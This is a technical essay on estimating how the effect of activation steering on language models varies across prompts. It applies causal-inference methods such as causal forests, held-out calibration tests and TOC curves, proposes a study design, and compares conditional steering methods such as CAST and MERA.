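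Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, estimate the effect directly with a causal forest. Each tree repeatedly splits people by their features so that the estimated effects differ as much as possible between the resulting groups. The estimate for a final group, or leaf, is the mean outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members. The forest averages the estimates from many trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

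A tree that searches for large differences will find some that are due to chance. Wager and Athey therefore use honest trees, which use each person's outcome either to choose the divisions or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both. One way is to split each tree's data in half. The halves change from tree to tree, so the forest uses everyone for both purposes. They prove that, under further conditions, the estimates are approximately normal around the true effect, which allows confidence intervals for τ(x).

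*Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) leaves honesty out of its main simulations because it requires large samples. It also cites earlier simulations of a randomised trial in which forests without honesty did better.

A large number of features is a more serious problem for steering. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the guarantees for causal forests require very few features. Without strong assumptions about the shape of τ(x), no method can reliably learn it once the number of features reaches about the logarithm of the sample size. For 10,000 prompts, that is about 9 features, but one activation in Llama 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers. This result concerns the worst case in very large samples, so a forest trained on whole activations might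 still predict well, but its confidence intervals would not be trustworthy.

### Testing the predictions instead of trusting them

Chernozhukov and colleagues get around this by not assuming that the model of τ(x) is correct. They train any model on half of the data, freeze it, and use the other half to test its predictions S(x). One test estimates the slope β in

τ(x) ≈ average effect + β (S(x) − mean of S)

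The slope β is 1 for a perfect model, and 0 if the predictions are noise or the effect is the same for every prompt. A slope clearly above 0 therefore shows that the effect varies and that the model predicts some of the variation. A slope of 0.4 would mean the predictions are too spread out, and a developer should shrink them towards the average by 60%.

Another test sorts the people in the held-out half by predicted effect, divides them into groups, such as fifths, and estimates the average effect in each group. Estimating effects without held-out data can be badly misleading. In a simulation of 1,000 people where the true effect was zero for everyone, a random forest's predictions, averaged within groups, seemed to show large differences. The estimates from held-out data were much closer to zero.

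Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest forcing the group effects to rise with the predicted rank, which makes the estimates more precise if the ranking is right. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) doesn't assume this. Leaving the assumption out seems better for steering, since a developer would want to know if the group with the lowest predicted effects actually responds well.

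The results also depend on how the data are split in half, and a researcher could keep trying new splits until one looks good. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over many splits and report the median estimate and the medians of the confidence limits. This method requires them to lower the stated confidence level, for example from 95% to 90%. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) provides a central limit theorem for estimators that combine several splits, and applies it to these group effects.

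Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, evaluate the whole ranking. For each share u of the population, they calculate how much larger the effect is among the top-ranked people than among everyone:

TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect overall

The targeting operator characteristic (TOC) is zero for every u if the ranking is unrelated to the effect. The area under the TOC curve, AUTOC, summarises the ranking in one number and gives most weight to the people at the top. The Qini coefficient multiplies TOC(u) by u before taking the area, so it weights the two ends of the ranking equally. In simulations with 400 people, AUTOC was better at detecting a useful ranking when only about 10% responded to the treatment, and Qini was better when most did. A developer mainly worried about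 a few prompts on which steering backfires could rank prompts by predicted harm and use AUTOC.

These measures use only the order of the scores, so they can compare different kinds of rules. Doctors often treat the patients at highest risk without estimating who would benefit most. Yadlowsky and colleagues warn that some of these patients may be too sick for the treatment to help. The earlier rule of steering only where a classifier predicts that the unsteered model will fail has the same weakness, because steering may not help on some of those prompts.

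A good method may also find no significant evidence that an effect varies. Yadlowsky and colleagues found none in two large trials of blood pressure treatment, but found robust evidence in a marketing trial.

### Regressing the measured effect on prompt features

Künzel and colleagues introduce the X-learner by imagining that researchers could observe individual effects and regress them on people's features. A developer can do this with a language model, using any ordinary regression method to predict the measured effect on prompt i, written Dᵢ, from the prompt's features xᵢ, with no imputed outcomes. The developer can also check each prediction against the measured effect on a new prompt, whereas Wager and Athey explain that researchers usually can't check predicted effects directly against a test set. Each group effect is the average of Dᵢ over the prompts in that group.

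The one-outcome methods are still necessary when the score depends on a real user. Someone who has rated a steered answer can't rate the unsteered one as if seeing the topic for the first time, and a user who spends ten turns with a steered model can't have the same conversation again. In those cases, the developer has to randomly assign users to the steered or unsteered model and could estimate the effect with an X-learner or a causal forest.

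Even with both outcomes, the features may not explain much of the variation. Künzel and colleagues split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

error = variation in the effect among prompts with the same x + error in estimating τ(x)

More prompts reduce only the second part. Noise in the measured effects adds to the first part. In the earlier example of questions and instructions, the total variance was 0.31, of which 0.07 was noise, so even a model that predicted every true effect exactly could explain only 77% of the variance in Dᵢ.

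Using the unsteered score as a feature creates a false effect modifier if the same answers are also used to measure the effect. Take the earlier example with five answers per condition and success rates of 0.2 unsteered and 0.6 steered on every prompt. The true effect is 0.4 on all prompts, but the average measured effect will be 0.6 for prompts with no unsteered successes and 0.2 for prompts with two. This happens because the same chance error appears in the feature and, with the opposite sign, in Dᵢ. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because their measurements have it too. The solution is to use one set of unsteered answers for the feature and a separate set for the effect.

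If a test set contains paraphrases of training prompts, a model can score well by memorizing the requests. Near-duplicates also make the results look more precise than they are. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between effects within a template, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. For 1,000 prompts from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the average is about as precise as one from 180 independent prompts.

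A model that predicts effects for known concepts may fail on a new one. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, face a similar problem with four trials of two antidepressants. They estimate τ(x) separately in each trial, then combine the estimates into an interval for patients in a new setting. This interval includes the variation between trials, so it can be much wider than a confidence interval for the average. Suppose the effect of steering on a certain kind of prompt has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across 20 concepts. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.11 to 0.19, but the interval for the next concept runs from about −0.05 to 0.35. This calculation assumes that the new concept comes from the same population as the first 20, which is doubtful if those were all writing styles and the new one is honesty.

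### A study of steered prompts

The design proposed below is not an established procedure. Gadgil and colleagues came close when they trained networks on measured steerability, but their networks predicted the best layer, not the size or sign of the effect. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) does estimate conditional effects with steered text, but its treatment is a property of the text, whereas here the treatment is the steering vector. The paper uses sparse-autoencoder features to change that one property and estimates how the change affects an outcome, such as whether readers agree with the text.

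An embedding of the finished text can reveal whether the text was treated, which leaves no comparable treated and untreated texts, so Feldman and colleagues have to remove that information from the embedding. A developer avoids the problem by taking features from the prompt, which is the same with or without steering.

These are candidate effect modifiers, most of them suggested by results in earlier sections.

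| Feature | How to measure it before steering | Why the effect might vary with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the wanted answer | A or B, Yes or No | Steerability differed greatly between labels |
| Unsteered score | A separate set of unsteered answers | Less room to improve near a ceiling |
| Position along the vector | h·v̂ at the last prompt token | The activation may already resemble the positive examples |
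| Activation length | ‖h‖ at the steered layer | The same vector turns a long activation less |
| Local slope | v·g, from one backward pass | It approximates the effect of weak steering |
| Instructions | For, against or neutral | Opposing instructions weakened some vectors |
| Kind of request, language, turn number | Labels | Effects on coherence differed between languages and turns |
| Meaning of the prompt | A text embedding | It may capture differences that nobody listed |

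Computing the local slope requires a differentiable score, such as the logit difference between two answers. For written text, the log probability of a typical opening could serve as the score, but less reliably.

A study of moderate size could run as follows:

1. Choose 20 concepts and build a vector for each. Set the layer, token positions and strength on prompts that have no other role in the study, then keep them fixed.
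2. Write 500 requests in two wordings each, covering several kinds of task. This gives 1,000 prompts.
3. For each prompt, sample 20 answers without steering and 10 with each vector. Use half of the unsteered answers for the baseline feature and the other half for the effect. Have a judge rate the behaviour and coherence separately.
4. Set aside five concepts and half of the requests, keeping both wordings of a request together. Train on the remaining concepts and requests.
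5. Test on new requests for known concepts, then on new requests for new concepts. Report β, the group effects and the TOC curve for each test.
6. Shuffle the measured effects between requests within each concept, train and test again, and repeat this many times. The real model should beat nearly all the shuffled ones.

This takes 220,000 answers, less than a sixth of the number in ASTEER. Judging the answers would take more resources than generating them, because the judge has to rate each unsteered answer for all 20 concepts.

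Shuffling within concepts matters because a model could otherwise beat the shuffled ones just by predicting larger effects for concepts that are easy to steer. For the same reason, β should be estimated from effects and predictions measured relative to their concept's average. Confidence intervals should treat each request as one unit. Yadlowsky and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing half of the observations, so here one would repeatedly draw half of the requests, with all their wordings and concepts.

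The simplest baseline predicts the same effect for every prompt. Ashouri and Henderson compare a flexible model with a version of it that keeps the effect constant, and use nested cross-validation to put a confidence interval on the difference in prediction error. When effects are measured, the constant version predicts the concept's average effect in the training data. If prompt features don't predict effects on new requests more accurately than this average, the developer has no reason to use them.

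*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) used a small paired comparison, asking a model questions about 400 entities, such as songs and movies, with and without steering it to decline. Steering raised the number of declined questions from 132 to 316. The model switched from answering to declining on 197 prompts and from declining to answering on 13, a net change of 46 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). The change ranged from 42 points for songs to 52 for movies, so the kind of entity would help little in deciding which prompts to steer. Repeated answers to the 13 prompts would show whether steering caused the switches to answering or they were noise.

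### Deciding which prompts to steer

Suppose a vector has a mean effect of +0.10 over 1,000 held-out prompts, and the 200 prompts with the lowest predicted effects have a mean effect of −0.15. Steering every prompt gains 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 successes. Those 200 prompts contribute −30 to that total, so leaving them unsteered raises it to 130, or 0.13 per prompt across all 1,000. In the notation above, the top 80% have a mean effect of 130/800 = 0.1625, so TOC(0.8) is 0.1625 − 0.10 = 0.0625.

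The −0.15 must be measured on prompts that were not used to train the model or choose the cut-off. Otherwise, noise alone can produce a similar result. If the true effect is +0.10 on every prompt and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the 200 prompts with the lowest measured effects will average about −0.32. Leaving them unsteered would seem to raise the gain to 0.16 per prompt but would actually lower it to 0.08.

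Steering can also make answers incoherent. Let c be the cost of one incoherent answer, measured in successes. The developer should then steer when

predicted gain in behaviour − c × predicted rise in incoherence > 0

The table divides the same 1,000 prompts into three groups by predicted effect and sets c = 1.

| Group | Prompts | Effect on behaviour | Rise in incoherence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
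| Lowest predictions | 200 | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Middle | 300 | +0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Highest predictions | 500 | +0.23 | 0.06 | +0.17 |

The net gain per prompt is 0.030 from steering everything, 0.076 from leaving out the lowest group, and 0.085 from steering only the highest. Including the cost makes the middle group not worth steering. (If the judge already counts an incoherent answer as a failure, c should cover only the additional harm, such as a user losing trust in the system.)

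The estimates are uncertain, so a cautious developer might steer a group only if the lower confidence bound of its effect is above zero. Wager and Athey describe a similar test of whether a drug's expected benefit is smaller than its cost. Suppose that incoherence carries no penalty and that effects within a group have a standard deviation of 0.6. The middle group's mean effect of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.6/√300 = 0.035, so its one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05 − 1.645 × 0.035 = −0.007. The cautious developer would not steer this group, and the gain would fall from 0.13 to 0.115 per prompt if the estimates are right.

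Whether that caution makes sense depends on what happens without steering. If the vector controls writing style, leaving a doubtful prompt unsteered does little harm. If it is a safety measure, the developer might instead steer by default and skip only prompts in groups whose upper bound is below zero. The developer would then steer the middle group but not the lowest, whose upper bound is about −0.08. Prompts unlike any in the study also need a default, because no group's average is strong evidence of how steering would affect them.

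### Steering by topic

Most existing methods that steer only some inputs decide when to steer with a detector, not an estimate of steering's effect. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best known of these methods, conditional activation steering (CAST), which is designed for rules such as "if the prompt is about hate speech, refuse". Besides the steering vector, CAST has a condition vector that represents a category of prompts. To build one for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, paired each with an ordinary instruction and took the main direction in which their activations differed.

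For a new prompt, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto the condition vector. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector from then on. A grid search chooses the layer, threshold and side that separate the two categories with the highest F1 score. On Hermes 2 Pro, for example, CAST steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

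The table gives refusal rates before and after conditional steering on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that Lee and colleagues did not use for training.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Steering without the condition increased refusals on both kinds of prompt, but refusal is desirable on only one of them. A topic detector solves this problem well because the topic determines whether the developer wants the model to refuse. It doesn't help with anti-steerable prompts. If the refusal vector makes the model less likely to refuse a particular harmful request, CAST will still add the vector, and the F1 score won't reflect the mistake because it measures only how well the detector sorts prompts into categories.

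Developers can also combine conditions, or reverse one to make a model refuse everything outside a topic. Reversing a condition worked better for topics that differ more in meaning from the others, such as hate speech, than for less distinct ones, such as legal opinions. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the collateral damage from such interventions, likewise trains its version of the CAST detector on safe and unsafe prompts rather than on measured effects.

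### Steering by predicted error or current state

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, try to correct a model's errors and leave it unsteered when no confident correction is possible. Their method is called MERA. According to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), it uses a probe p̂ that predicts the model's error from an activation. If the predicted error is above a threshold t, MERA adds the shortest vector r that satisfies

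p̂(h + r) ≤ t

MERA leaves an activation unchanged if its predicted error is already below the threshold. It comes closer to estimating an effect than CAST does, because it predicts the error after steering as well as before. But the predicted error can fall without the answer improving. For example, moving the activation far enough along a linear probe's direction will always bring the predicted error below the threshold, whatever the later layers do with the result. Hedström and colleagues also calibrate when and how much to steer, and prove that the method either improves performance or abstains. Steering can still do harm on some prompts even when it improves performance overall.

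*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that a model's activations on medical questions contained enough information to predict its failures, but none of the steering methods tested reliably raised accuracy. Applying one shared vector to every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. That method and a more targeted one made 2 to 3.6 correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected. The probe used to predict failures was still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, since accuracy on the remaining questions rose steadily as more of the uncertain ones were withheld. These results don't show that MERA fails, because it chooses its vectors differently, but they do show that steering's effect has to be measured even when a probe predicts errors well.

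Other rules depend on whether the model is already in the desired state. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the sentiment, readability and other properties of summaries. In one test, they projected each token's activation onto the line between the mean activations of the negative and positive examples, and skipped steering for that token if the projection lay beyond the positive mean. With Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control, especially for readability. The rule assumes that steering wouldn't help a token already past the positive mean. Earlier steering influences the activations the rule uses, so only the decision for the first token is based on a feature of the prompt. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* similarly monitors the model as it reasons, and intervenes only when the output of certain attention heads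 moves too far from the pattern in correct answers.

*Dr. No* (2026), which steers vision-language models to decline unanswerable questions, does use a feature available before steering. Its optional gate adjusts the steering strength according to how active the abstention features are at the last token of the prompt. On maths questions, steering Qwen3.5-2B produced the largest gains on the sets where the unsteered model abstained least. This suggests that the unsteered abstention rate is an effect modifier, but there were only three sets, and the ones with the least abstention also had the most room for improvement.

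| Method | What it conditions on | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| CAST (Lee and colleagues) | Category of the prompt | Topic |
| MERA (Hedström and colleagues) | Output of an error probe | Error before and after steering, according to the probe |
| Conditional test (Braun and colleagues) | Current token's position along the vector | Nothing; it assumes no need to steer past the positive mean |
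| *Dr. No* | Abstention features at the last prompt token | Whether the model is already inclined to abstain |

Each of these rules produces a score that could rank prompts, although none uses a model fitted to the measured difference between steered and unsteered answers. A developer could therefore compare a topic detector, an error probe and a regression on measured effects by calculating their TOC curves on the same held-out prompts. If the topic detector ranked the prompts as well as the regression did, it would be the better choice because it is simpler.
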